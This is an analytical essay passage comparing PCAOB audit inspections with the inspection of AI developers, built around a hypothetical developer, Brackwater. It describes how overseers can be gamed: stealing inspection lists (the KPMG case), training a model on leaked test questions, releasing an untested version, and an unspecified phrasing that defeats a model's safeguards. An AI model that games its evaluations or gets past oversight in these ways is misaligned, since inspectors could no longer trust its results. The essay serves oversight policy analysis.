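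The harm to safer clients is the less certain result. The increase in ignored warnings was only marginally significant, though a preliminary study with 44 participants found a clearer increase. The students also knew almost exactly which client inspectors would choose, whereas real auditors have to guess. A further version of the experiment, with a looser limit on effort, suggested that the harm occurs only when people are short of resources. Auditors often are in the busy season, as are AI safety teams two weeks before a launch.

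*Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime* (2024) also found that auditors neglected clients with a lower risk of inspection when their resources were tightest, although some of their other responses to inspection could benefit investors. In *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions*, Detzen, Gold and Wright gave 182 experienced auditors a planning task for a single audit and varied the chance that inspectors would look at a particular account. As the researchers had predicted, the auditors focused on the risk of inspection and gave less attention to the risk that the accounts were wrong.

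Fear of inspection can also offset other bad incentives. *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, an experiment with professional auditors, found that they put in less effort when they were about to hand a client over to another partner, but that a high risk of inspection roughly cancelled out this effect.

In a summary of research on inspection pressure, the American Accounting Association suggests that regulators consider more random inspections, so that auditors have less reason to guess which audits will be inspected. The PCAOB announced in 2020 that it would choose more audits at random. Mike Wilkins, an accounting professor quoted in the University of Kansas' *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model*, questioned making the change without knowing its upsides and downsides. Bhaskar also warns that random selection could make auditors more anxious if they can't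 manage the risk. Even so, some random selection seems worth the added anxiety.

If inspectors review every major release at Brackwater, the company gains nothing by guessing which release they will choose, but it could still guess which tests they will examine. If they always start with the simulated attacks on power grids, for example, Brackwater might run that test carefully and rush the one on biological weapons.

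### Documentation that adds no assurance

*PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews of auditors from different ranks and firms, conducted between 2012 and 2017. The auditors described inspectors as prosecutor, judge and jury. They thought inspection had improved audits but had also caused problems. Because passing mattered so much, firms managed the impression they made on inspectors and adopted "functionally stupid" practices, in the paper's phrase, such as documenting excessively and ticking boxes instead of thinking critically. Some auditors worried that the focus on audit process was making them worse accountants.

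The Alabama dissertation reports a small experiment with 48 auditors, some of whom were reminded that their firm or the PCAOB might later review the audit. Those auditors budgeted more hours, planned more testing and proposed higher fees, but their judgements were no more conservative. The extra testing might still have caught errors, but the result suggests that a regulator shouldn't treat hours as proof of a tougher audit.

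Documentation is useful because an inspector can't check a decision that nobody recorded. The problem is paperwork written for the inspector after the decision has been made. Brackwater could respond to the finding about Heron with a 200-page safety file for every release, but it would do more good to record which version of the model each test used and have the release software block any untested version.

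### The complaint about second-guessing

Auditors often say that inspectors second-guess reasonable judgements. Suppose Marlow Reed visited the four of Tilden's six warehouses that held 85% of the furniture, and had reasons to think the other two were low-risk. A year later, an inspector might decide that the firm should have visited five. No standard sets the number, so Marlow Reed could fairly feel that it received a deficiency for a difference of opinion.

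Johnson, Keune and Winchel (2019) interviewed 20 experienced auditors for *US Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process*. The auditors said that wanting a clean inspection report had substantially changed their audit procedures and quality control, but they questioned parts of the inspection process and what inspectors expected. Johnson and colleagues conclude that auditors comply because they fear enforcement, not because they agree with the PCAOB about what makes a good audit. Some auditors also weighed the costs and benefits of complying, so they might comply less if the costs rose.

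The partners in a larger survey by Houston and Stefaniak had similar complaints. All 107 came from large firms and had been through at least one PCAOB inspection. According to Bhaskar, they said that deficiencies hurt their pay, promotion and reputation, and that their firms couldn't raise fees enough to cover the extra work. One described the "tremendous pressure" on audit teams. A majority thought PCAOB inspectors understood their firm's methods less well than its internal reviewers did and gave less useful feedback.

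These complaints deserve some weight. Inspectors have less time with a client than the auditors had, and they may know how things turned out. In an experiment on peer review by Emby and colleagues, reviewers who knew about a bad outcome rated the evidence pointing to it as more important than other reviewers did. An inspector who knows that two of Tilden's warehouses were empty will find it hard to be fair to an auditor who had good reasons not to visit them.

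Auditors, however, have an obvious interest in calling a finding a matter of opinion. *A Multi-Method Analysis of the PCAOB's Relationship With the Audit Profession* examined the letters that large firms wrote in response to their inspection reports in the PCAOB's early years. Firms whose letters were more negative in tone tended to have more findings in later inspections that led a client to restate its accounts, and the PCAOB was more likely to later publish Part II criticisms that they had failed to fix. So on average, firms that complained more seem to have had more serious problems. Some complaints may still be right, and firms need a formal way to dispute findings, but this pattern is a reason not to treat loud objections as evidence of bad inspectors.

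The complaint will probably be justified more often in AI, which has fewer settled standards. Inspectors could reduce the problem by separating deficiencies from disagreements about how much testing is enough. If Brackwater had no evidence about the released version of Heron, almost anyone would call that a deficiency. If it ran 40 simulated attacks and the inspector would have preferred 80, the inspector should report that as a disagreement.

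### Shaping what inspectors learn

Firms can also prepare their staff for inspectors' questions. KPMG's training materials stressed giving the "best first answer", particularly at the first meeting, because its national office believed that good answers significantly affected whether the PCAOB found deficiencies.

Some coaching before an inspection is reasonable. A nervous junior auditor who forgets that a colleague visited the warehouse could cause a false finding, and a little practice might prevent that. But coaching becomes a way to hide problems if the team learns to answer only the literal question. An inspector who asks "Did anyone test the stock?" may hear a truthful "yes" when the team tested only one warehouse out of six. Inspectors can guard against this by asking for the underlying records and speaking to junior staff, who may know more about what happened and have had less coaching.

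Before any interview starts, an AI developer can limit what an outside evaluator will learn by leaving certain models, logs or employees out of the access contract. The evaluator may then write a report that is accurate but covers only what the developer was willing to show.

### The stolen inspection lists at KPMG

KPMG went much further, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts the firm admitted. PCAOB inspectors had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they inspected in 2013 (46%, up from 34% the year before), and the SEC's accounting staff were highly critical.

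KPMG's national office first prepared for inspections legitimately, by setting up monitoring programmes in which specialists worked with audit teams and reviewed their files. One programme covered how banks estimate losses on bad loans, an area where inspectors had found many deficiencies.

The firm also hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. The first control to fail was therefore the PCAOB's protection of its own data, because an inspector who was leaving to join KPMG could still copy the plans for inspecting it.

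The people who ran KPMG's quality control should have stopped Sweet from using the files, but they wanted them. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality, told him to be "completely loyal to KPMG and KPMG only". Thomas Whittle, the partner responsible for dealing with PCAOB inspections, got the full list from Sweet and forwarded it to Middendorf.

Locking files worked as a control in 2015. KPMG had already locked the files for all but two of the listed audits, and nobody appears to have changed any working papers. But Sweet told some partners why inspectors had chosen their audits, which helped the partners tailor their answers. He also gave the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict which audits inspectors would choose the next year.

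Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector, passed Sweet more confidential information in May and June 2015, and joined KPMG that August. In March 2016, Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry about missing a promotion, telephoned her and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients on the board's next inspection list. Wada was assigned to a different audit firm at the time, so the PCAOB had apparently failed to restrict the list to people who needed it.

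This time the files were still open, because KPMG had signed its opinions on these clients but auditors then had 45 days to assemble the final file. That period was for administrative work, since an auditor must finish the audit before signing. Sweet, Holder and others went through the working papers for seven banks and suggested revisions to the audit teams. David Britt, another partner, told colleagues that this was an ordinary follow-up for all 35 banks in the monitoring programme. The 45-day window failed as a control because it let people who knew which files inspectors would read revise them first.

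The inspections didn't catch the scheme. Unlike in earlier years, inspectors had no comments on the banks' general loan-loss estimates. They even called two of the audits that Sweet had reviewed "positive quality events", meaning the PCAOB wanted to learn what had made them so good. Whittle worried that if KPMG couldn't get the next year's list, the deficiencies would return and be hard to explain.

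After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found loan-loss deficiencies in six of them. This is close to an ideal test for display, because it compares audits that KPMG knew inspectors would see with similar audits that it didn't. If the seven revised audits and the ten replacements had been equally good, the chance that all six deficient audits would be among the replacements would have been about 2%. The inspectors knew about the cheating by then and may have looked harder, so the true gap could have been smaller.

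In early 2017, Wada leaked the next year's inspection choices, including a list of 47 audits that Holder believed was final. These audits were still in progress, which gave KPMG even more room to improve the files. When Sweet asked what to do with the list, Middendorf replied that it was "too good not to use". Sweet warned one partner about her coming inspection, and she suspected that the firm had confidential information. The scheme was finally exposed when her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB.

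KPMG's auditors also cheated on internal training exams. They emailed each other answers, and some partners asked their subordinates for them. Some of these exams covered training that the SEC had ordered after an earlier audit failure.

Until November 2015, auditors could pass even more easily by lowering the pass mark, which they could do by editing the web link to each exam. Some passed with less than 25% of their answers correct, and 28 people lowered the mark at least four times. A basic technical control had failed. The firm's ethics hotline had also failed, because nobody used it to report the sharing of answers before the firm's investigation began. Two partners later deleted relevant documents.

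In January 2018, the SEC charged six people over the leaks. Federal prosecutors also brought criminal charges against all six. An SEC enforcement director called their conduct "literally stealing the exam" (SEC, *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, 2018). In June 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The firm now locks its electronic files within two business days of signing an opinion.

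AI developers could lock their records too. Brackwater could keep its test results and release approvals in a log that staff can add to but not edit, so that an inspector could tell which explanations were added later. If inspectors review every major release, there is no list of targets to steal. But an inspector who tests models independently will have test questions, which would be even more valuable than such a list. A developer that got hold of them could train its model to pass, and the result might look like a "positive quality event".

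### The dismissals at OpenAI

The KPMG scheme ended because people learned of a partner's suspicions and acted on them. Inspectors of AI developers will also depend on employees who are willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how safe employees would feel doing so.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no further details of what they had done.

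The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

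The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR but told it something he wasn't allowed to share. OpenAI may also have applied a vague rule strictly because it disliked what he said. Companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses an attacker could use, and the KPMG case shows how much damage people can do by passing on confidential information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators, which seems fair given what is publicly known.

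The case doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for telling an inspector the truth. It also doesn't test legal protection for people who speak to a government inspector, because METR is a private non-profit that OpenAI had invited. The PCAOB's rules oblige an auditor to answer its inspectors' questions, whereas Korbak, from what the two sides have said, was relying on his job description.

The dismissals do show that inviting an evaluator in doesn't settle what employees may tell it. That uncertainty could do harm even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers. An employee who notices a problem with a test now has to wonder whether telling METR would count as doing their job or as mishandling sensitive information, and the safest choice is to say nothing. The researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.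 They aren't neutral judges of that, but METR would find it hard to check because it can't count what employees decide not to tell it.

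## Correcting deficiencies and publishing them

What people tell an inspector depends partly on who else will hear it. Suppose inspectors have found that Marlow Reed failed to visit some warehouses, and that its bonus scheme was behind the failure. The firm, the government, Tilden's audit committee and the public might all want to know, and American law treats each of them differently.

| Reader | The unvisited warehouses (Part I.A) | The bonus scheme (Part II) |
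|---|---|---|
| Marlow Reed | Learns everything | Learns everything |
| The SEC and state regulators | Receive the finding | Receive the criticism |
| Tilden's audit committee | Reads about an unnamed client, unless Marlow Reed tells it more | Learns about it only if Marlow Reed tells it, or fails to fix it in time |
| The public | Reads about an unnamed client | Learns about it only if Marlow Reed fails to fix it in time |

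The audit committee, which could replace Marlow Reed, may therefore know no more than the public does.

### The 12-month rule

The U.S. Code bars the PCAOB from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality control system if the firm addresses them "to the satisfaction of the Board" within 12 months of the report's date. Firms that fail to do so go on a public list, according to PCAOB's *Remediation*, and the board publishes the criticisms in an expanded version of the report. The PCAOB (2026) posted two of these expanded reports on September 1.

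The 12 months are a deadline for the firm. The board then has to judge the firm's work, and that can take much longer. Slides that PCAOB staff prepared for discussion in 2026 include a timeline for a firm that the board inspects every year. Here it is with Marlow Reed's audit of Tilden filled in:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | Tilden's financial year ends |
| April to August 2025 | Inspectors review Marlow Reed's 2024 audits |
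| March 31, 2026 | The board dates its final report, and the 12 months begin |
| June 30, 2026 | Target date for publishing Part I |
| March 31, 2027 | Marlow Reed's time to fix the bonus scheme runs out |
| July to December 2027 | The board decides whether the fix was good enough, if it meets a target the staff have proposed |
| July 2027 to March 2030 | The board decides, if it takes as long as it has in the past (four months to three years) |

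In the slowest cases, investors would first read about the bonus scheme more than five years after the financial year in question, by which time Marlow Reed could have finished five more audits of Tilden.

Delays like this have happened. In October 2011, the PCAOB published Part II criticisms of a Big Four firm for the first time, according to Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011). The criticisms came from a 2007 inspection of Deloitte. Inspectors had called the firm's quality controls a "cause for concern" and thought its culture might be partly to blame. The board had written the report in 2008, according to Cooley's *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte*. Investors who read it in 2011 couldn't tell whether it still described the firm. *No news is bad news*, a study of the years 2007 to 2015, describes Part II reports coming out one to four years later than expected.

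### What counts as a correction

The phrase "to the satisfaction of the Board" is vague, and firms have asked what it means. The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff paper that the board has not adopted, looks for patterns in 34 firms' attempts to satisfy the board.

Successful firms usually identified the cause of the problem and then changed several things at once. One found that its teams had too little time to plan, so it revised its timetables and staffing. Others hired an experienced partner to review audits before signing, or made staff pass a test after training. Unsuccessful firms repeated a course that hadn't worked before, or asserted without evidence that their staff were careful. One held training for the seven partners who review other partners' audits, but only two attended.

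By these standards, Marlow Reed couldn't satisfy the board by training everyone to count furniture, because the partners already know how. The firm would have to change the bonus scheme and show that partners now behave differently.

The staff treat later inspection results only as supporting evidence, so a strong fix can pass even if the next inspection goes badly, and good results can't make up for a weak fix. They have a reason to be cautious, because the next inspection may cover audits that the firm did before the fix, and a handful of audits is a noisy test anyway. But the board could also end up approving a well-documented remedy that doesn't work. The staff reduce this risk somewhat by marking down policies that firms adopted and then ignored. Still, a board that takes three years to decide will have seen several more inspections, and it would be odd to give them little weight.

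Fixes for first-time criticisms are far more likely to pass than fixes for repeated ones, so the public hears mostly about problems that persist. A firm that developed a new problem every year and fixed each one on time could keep all of them secret.

### For and against secrecy

Supporters of the 12-month rule say it makes firms more candid. A firm can answer every question inspectors ask without volunteering its own analysis of what went wrong. Marlow Reed will be more willing to write down that its bonus scheme caused the skipped visits if investors and their lawyers aren't going to read it next month.

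The rule also gives firms a reason to correct deficiencies, because they can still avoid publicity by doing so. If the board published everything at once, firms would be embarrassed whether or not they fixed anything. Aobdia's finding that audits improved most when a firm had also received a Part II criticism fits this argument. It doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, though, since firms might have responded just as well, or better, to immediate publication.

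The threat also has to be believable, and until 2011 the largest firms had no example of what would happen if they failed.

The main argument against secrecy is that readers learn about the deficiencies in a firm's audits but not their cause. Marlow Reed's bonus scheme affects all the firm's clients, so it would be a much better reason to worry about next year's audits than the skipped warehouses.

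### Do clients use the reports?

The best evidence for this argument comes from Lennox and Pittman (2010), who compared how clients reacted to PCAOB reports and to the old peer reviews. They collected 545 PCAOB reports issued by the end of 2007. Almost half listed no weaknesses, and the rest listed from one to more than 15. Lennox and Pittman found that the number of weaknesses did not predict whether an audit firm gained or lost clients over the following year, even after they adjusted for inspectors looking at more audits, and so finding more weaknesses, at bigger firms.

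Clients did respond to peer reviews. After a peer review with no weaknesses, 16.6% of firms gained clients overall and 8.0% lost them. After one with a qualified or adverse opinion, 6.2% gained clients and 26.6% lost them. The peer reviews included an overall verdict on the firm and a list of weaknesses in its quality control, both of which PCAOB reports leave out. Both mattered to clients. Quality control weaknesses had about twice as much effect on client numbers as weaknesses in individual audits, whose effect wasn't consistently significant.

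So the law keeps secret roughly the information that clients used. Lennox and Pittman concluded that people knew less about audit firms' quality under the new system than under the old one, and they tentatively supported publishing quality control weaknesses and an overall rating.

These findings call for some caution because only 64 of the 1,982 peer reviews had a qualified or adverse opinion, most of the firms in both groups were small, and the PCAOB reports came from the board's first few years. Clients may also have trusted peer reviews more than they should have. A clear verdict is easier to act on than a list of defects, whether or not it is more accurate. One version of Zhang and Gunny's study found no evidence that peer reviews distinguished good auditors from bad ones, though Lennox and Pittman cite a study of insurance data that linked bad reviews to overworked staff and risky clients.

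Later research found that clients reacted somewhat to PCAOB reports. Abbott, Gunny and Zhang found that small firms lost clients after reports that cited accounting errors. Aobdia and Shroff found that the market share of auditors outside the United States rose by 3.5% to 6.4% after an inspection, unless the report was very critical, according to Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB’s Effect on Auditor Market Share*. Clients there seem to have treated the inspection itself as a mark of quality. That helps good auditors in countries where local oversight is weak, but probably not American firms, which all face inspection.

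### Do investors?

Investors can mark down Tilden's shares only if they know that inspectors faulted its audit. PCAOB reports don't name clients, but readers can work out which audit the inspectors reviewed if the audit firm has only one or two clients. Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues used such cases in *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality* to test whether investors respond to inspectors' findings.

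Companies' share prices rose after an inspection report with no deficiencies and fell after a report with some, but only if investors could link the company to a particular result. The reactions were stronger when the information was more recent, and an earlier version of the paper, *Market-Based Incentives for Optimal Audit Quality*, describes delay as making the reports less informative. In the period that Lennox and Pittman studied, reports came out an average of eight and a half months after the inspection ended.

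This suggests that naming clients and publishing faster would give investors information they would use. But the companies that can be identified have tiny auditors, and investors probably know little else about how reliable those companies' accounts are. The same finding about one of Deloitte's clients might move the client's share price much less.

*The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting*, by Abbott, Buslepp and colleagues, found a similar divide between small and large auditors in share offerings from 2006 to 2019. When a listed company sells new shares, it usually has to offer them below the market price, partly because buyers suspect that managers know something they don't. In 864 offerings by clients of the smaller auditors, which the PCAOB inspects every three years, the discount was 1.7 percentage points bigger if the PCAOB's report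 on the auditor listed deficiencies. The average discount was about 10%. For a company selling shares with a market value of $50 million, the extra 1.7 points would mean raising about $850,000 less.

The effect was concentrated in companies that few analysts followed, and was stronger in those that had disclosed serious weaknesses in their own controls. It seemed to come only from reports less than two years old, though the evidence on age was weak. Companies with less reliable accounts may also choose weaker auditors, so investors could have been reacting partly to the company. Among 2,776 offerings by clients of the auditors inspected every year, the deficiency rate made no detectable difference. Every report on those auditors listed some deficiencies, so investors had no clean report for comparison.

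### What publicity does to the firm

In December 2007, the PCAOB issued a disciplinary order against Deloitte, its first against a Big Four firm. The order was a punishment, not an inspection report, but it shows how public criticism from the board can hurt a firm's business. In *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs* (2015), Boone and colleagues compared Deloitte with the other three firms. Over the next three years, Deloitte became worse at keeping and attracting clients, and its fees grew more slowly. Yet Boone and colleagues found little or no evidence that Deloitte's audits had been worse than its rivals' before the order, or different from them afterwards.

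Perhaps the usual measures of audit quality were too crude to detect a difference. If the measures were accurate, though, Deloitte lost business over a problem that wasn't typical of its work, and losing business didn't improve that work. The effect also didn't last as a general deterrent. *Audit Market Response to PCAOB Censures of US Big 4 Firms* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2019) found that investors and audit committees did not react in the same way to the next two orders against Big Four firms. Investors and committees may have learned that one bad audit is weak evidence about a firm that does thousands, or they may just have become used to such news. A regulator that relies on publicity to punish firms can't assume that later announcements will hurt as much as the first.

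Publishing inspection findings also increases the risk that an audit firm gets sued, according to research co-authored by Nathan Lundstrom and described in the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020). This risk gives firms another reason to do better work, but also to dispute the wording of inspection reports.

Some clients use the reports to decide whether to dismiss their auditor, which nobody intended. In a thesis at Bocconi University, Mert found that companies involved in misconduct dismissed auditors whose inspection findings related to that misconduct, and that this helped the companies avoid litigation for a while. Powerful finance chiefs seemed to be behind the dismissals. If Tilden's finance chief had been recording furniture that didn't exist, a report criticizing Marlow Reed's stock checks would be a warning that the firm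 was about to check the stock properly.

### Appeals

A firm can contest a finding twice. It can first object in writing to the draft report, and the board can change any finding for any reason. If the finding stays in the final report, the firm has 30 days from receiving that report to ask the SEC to review the finding.

Under SEC rules in the Federal Register (2010), the board can't publish any of the report during the 30-day window for appeals unless the firm agrees. If the firm appeals, the disputed parts automatically stay secret while the SEC considers them, and the board publishes the rest. The SEC expected that this wouldn't encourage firms to appeal just to delay publication, because it can refuse to hear a case and sets a high standard for those it hears.

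According to King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), the SEC then has 30 days to decide whether to take the case and another 75 to rule, unless it has good cause to take longer. If Marlow Reed received its report on March 31, 2026, and both the firm and the SEC used every day available, the SEC would rule by August 13, about six weeks after the target date for publishing Part I. An appeal that keeps to the timetable is therefore a small delay compared with the years the board can take over Part II.

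To win, the firm must show that the finding was "arbitrary and capricious" or conflicted with the purposes of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Persuading the SEC that another inspector might have reached a different view isn't enough. If the firm succeeds, the SEC can order the board to revise the report or keep the passage secret permanently, under its *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (Regulation P)*. A firm can also appeal against a decision that it failed to fix a Part II criticism, but it can't use that appeal to reopen the original criticism.

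King & Spalding, which represents audit firms, told them in July 2026 that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. It pointed to new leaders at the SEC and the PCAOB who wanted less aggressive inspections. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in December 2025 that a fresh look at the inspection programme could help "avoid unnecessary inspection findings". But the legal standard hasn't changed, and two SEC officials called it a "high hurdle" in May.

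This is evidence of what lawyers are advising, and they would earn fees from the appeals. It is much weaker evidence of who wins. King & Spalding reports more challenges in recent years and names four small audit firms whose reports had blacked-out passages. The board later republished two of the reports with the passages restored, though it may have revised them first. It reissued a third with new wording, which suggests that the audit firm won. It hasn't reissued the fourth, and King & Spalding suspects that the audit firm won that challenge too. Four examples are too few to calculate a success rate, and challenges to Part II criticisms stay private unless the audit firm fails to fix the problem.

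In its most troubling piece of advice, King & Spalding suggests that firms ask the SEC to remove every reference to redacted content, so that readers won't know a further finding ever existed. This would be fair to a firm whose finding was baseless, since a visible redaction may prompt clients to ask awkward questions. But it would also make a report with a deleted finding look the same as a clean one. CLS Blue Sky Blog already can't explain the Big Four's sudden improvement, partly because so much of the process is secret. The board could protect firms that win their disputes and still inform the public by publishing each year how many findings firms disputed and how many it withdrew.

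### Britain and Canada

Britain tells audit committees more than the United States does. The Financial Reporting Council gives the chair of a company's audit committee its findings on that company's audit, so Tilden's directors wouldn't have to rely on Marlow Reed. The Council also names the largest audit firms, publishes how many of their inspected audits earned each grade, and has published findings on their quality control without waiting 12 months to see whether they fix the problems. Large firms have continued to audit British companies under these rules. That counts against the view that inspection can't work without a secret Part II, although firms might have been more candid if Britain had one.

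The Canadian Public Accountability Board at first disclosed less than the PCAOB. For most of its history it published combined results that didn't show how each firm had done, and it relied on a voluntary protocol for firms to share findings with audit committees. It has since moved towards reports on individual firms and compulsory disclosure to audit committees. Both countries therefore treat the audit committee as a separate reader with a right to see the findings, which seems better than letting the firm decide whether to share them.

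### Sorting findings about an AI developer

An AI regulator couldn't copy the American division between Part I and Part II. In auditing, the findings kept secret would embarrass the firm if published, but they wouldn't endanger anyone. Some findings about an AI developer would help an attacker, and these could just as easily be about a single model as about the whole company.

Suppose inspectors at Brackwater make seven discoveries, some of them about Osprey, the model it released after Heron.

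| Finding | When the public learns of it |
|---|---|
| Brackwater tested one version of Heron and released another | At once |
| Managers dismissed 11 of 12 warnings because the schedule left no time to retest | At once |
| A certain way of phrasing requests gets past Osprey's safeguards | After correction, without the phrasing |
| A contractor's account could copy the whole of Osprey | After correction, in general terms |
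| Osprey took a particular series of steps to break into a simulated power grid | Never, though the public can learn that it succeeded |
| The inspectors' unused test questions are on a Brackwater server | The leak at once, the questions never |
| A named engineer told inspectors about the dismissed warnings | Never |

At an audit firm, the dismissed warnings would be a Part II criticism, and Brackwater could keep it private by fixing the problem within 12 months. There is little reason to allow that here, because the schedule will affect the next model and Lennox and Pittman's results suggest that outsiders make more use of such criticisms than of isolated defects. Publishing the criticism carries a small risk, because attackers would learn that Brackwater's models may have abilities that nobody has tested. But they could find that out by trying the models, and without publication Brackwater's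 customers would learn it last.

The PCAOB's rule is harder to apply to the security findings, because its penalty for failing to correct a problem is to publish it. If Brackwater did nothing about the contractor's account for 12 months, a regulator following that rule would tell potential thieves that the account was still open. This would penalize the people a stolen model could hurt. For these findings, the regulator needs a different penalty, such as a fine or a limit on the use of the model. It could also announce that Brackwater had missed a deadline to fix a serious security problem, without describing the problem. That would tell attackers little, since they presumably assume that every developer has some weaknesses.

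Twelve months is also far too long to leave such an account open. A developer can and should close it within a day. Changing a release schedule takes longer, but Brackwater could reasonably be required to do it before its next major release. The inspectors also need a deadline for deciding whether a correction is good enough. Without one, a finding that the public should see "after correction" could stay secret for years while the regulator decides, as has happened with the PCAOB.

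Some readers may need more information than the public gets. The government should hear about all safety and security problems immediately. Brackwater's board of directors should too, and directly from the inspectors. The position of audit committees in the United States shows what happens when inspectors don't report to them directly. If the phrasing that defeats Osprey also works on other companies' models, those companies need to know it before anyone announces that it exists. A hospital that uses Osprey may need a warning to switch off a feature, but the warning would have to leave out the reason, because a secret shared with thousands of customers would get out.

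Brackwater will be tempted to call every embarrassing finding a security risk. It may sometimes be right, and inspectors should hear its reasons but decide themselves what to withhold. METR based its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring partly on examples the public couldn't see, so readers had to trust its account of them. An inspector can make that trust easier by publishing its conclusion, the number of findings it has withheld and the broad reason for withholding each one. If half the findings on Brackwater were still secret after two years, outsiders could at least see that and ask why.

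## Regulatory capture and the independence of inspectors

When inspectors keep a finding secret, the public has to trust that they had a good reason. That trust would be misplaced if the firms had captured the regulator, meaning they had influenced it to put their interests ahead of the public's.

Many people at the PCAOB used to work for the firms it inspects, and some go back to them. This makes capture easy to allege, but Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), ask for stronger evidence. Anyone alleging capture should be able to say what the public interest requires, and show that the regulator moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry did something to cause the move.

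### Why a regulator might go easier

Suppose Marlow Reed received 12 Part I.A findings last year and four this year, with no change in how it audits. Regulatory capture is one of at least four possible explanations for the drop.

| Explanation | What happened | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The firm persuaded friendly board members to drop eight sound findings | Staff drafts with the findings in them, contacts between the firm and the board, and an independent reviewer who would have kept the findings |
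| Industry expertise | Inspectors who used to be auditors understood why the firm's unusual method works | Those inspectors are as strict with their old firms as with others, and outsiders accept their reasons |
| Political control | A new government told the PCAOB to inspect less | An open order from someone with the legal power to give it, covering all firms |
| Correction of overreach | Inspectors stopped faulting harmless gaps in paperwork | A second review shows that the auditor had enough evidence in the eight cases |

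These explanations can overlap. Audit firms might lobby a new government, which then lawfully orders the PCAOB to inspect less. That would also be capture if the lobbying caused the order and investors ended up worse off.

Inspectors can be captured without anyone trying to influence them. An inspector who has spent 20 years among auditors may sincerely think that a thinly documented audit is normal. There would be no improper contact to uncover, so the only way to detect the problem is to compare the inspector's judgements with those of people from outside the profession.

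### From the PCAOB to the audit firms

*The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB* (Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera, 2022) found that large audit firms tended to hire more former PCAOB employees after the PCAOB identified more deficiencies in their work. Firms that hired more of these employees had fewer deficiencies later.

UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires* describes an early version of the study. The researchers used LinkedIn profiles to find 104 people who had worked on PCAOB inspections and then took senior jobs at one of the 11 largest firms. They compared these moves with data on 2,361 inspections. A firm typically hired one such person in the 18 months after an inspection, but roughly two if it had about 16 deficiencies instead of about nine.

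A former inspector could reduce a firm's deficiencies by teaching people to audit better, by teaching them to write files that satisfy inspectors, or by bringing secrets such as the list of audits that inspectors plan to review. Hendricks argues that secrets would help immediately and then lose their value, while training takes time. Deficiencies fell in the year after the hiring, not in the same year, which fits training better. But former inspectors can keep getting secrets from old colleagues, as those at KPMG did, so the delay doesn't rule out leaks.

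As a check, the researchers looked at people who had moved to audit firms from the Financial Accounting Standards Board. They knew a lot about accounting but had no special knowledge of inspections, and hiring them wasn't associated with fewer deficiencies. This suggests that the PCAOB hires brought something beyond general accounting knowledge. The comparison has a weakness, though, because firms hired more people from the PCAOB after bad inspections but not more from the standards board. A firm that has just had an unusually bad inspection will probably do better next time anyway, and it may also be spending money on many other improvements. Either could make its new PCAOB hires look more useful than they were.

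In their published study, Hendricks and colleagues found no significant association between hiring former PCAOB inspectors and better audits. They conclude that former inspectors know how to perform and document work to the PCAOB's satisfaction, which doesn't necessarily make clients' accounts more reliable.

Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024), in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?*, reached a more favorable conclusion, finding that clients of firms that hired from the PCAOB had fewer restatements. Among clients at high risk of misstating their accounts, there were also fewer signs of managers manipulating profits, and auditors' opinions on internal controls were more accurate. According to George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?*, practitioners told the researchers that people at the PCAOB see the practices of many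 firms, while many partners have seen only their own firm's.

Former inspectors probably help firms with both skill and presentation. The second study is decent evidence that they bring some skill, because restatements shouldn't fall if they brought only presentation or secrets. But it has the same weakness, since firms hire these people while trying to improve in other ways. Maex favors temporary exchanges with strict rules against misconduct over attempts to stop people from moving between regulators and firms, and gives the SEC's fellowships for experienced accountants as a model.

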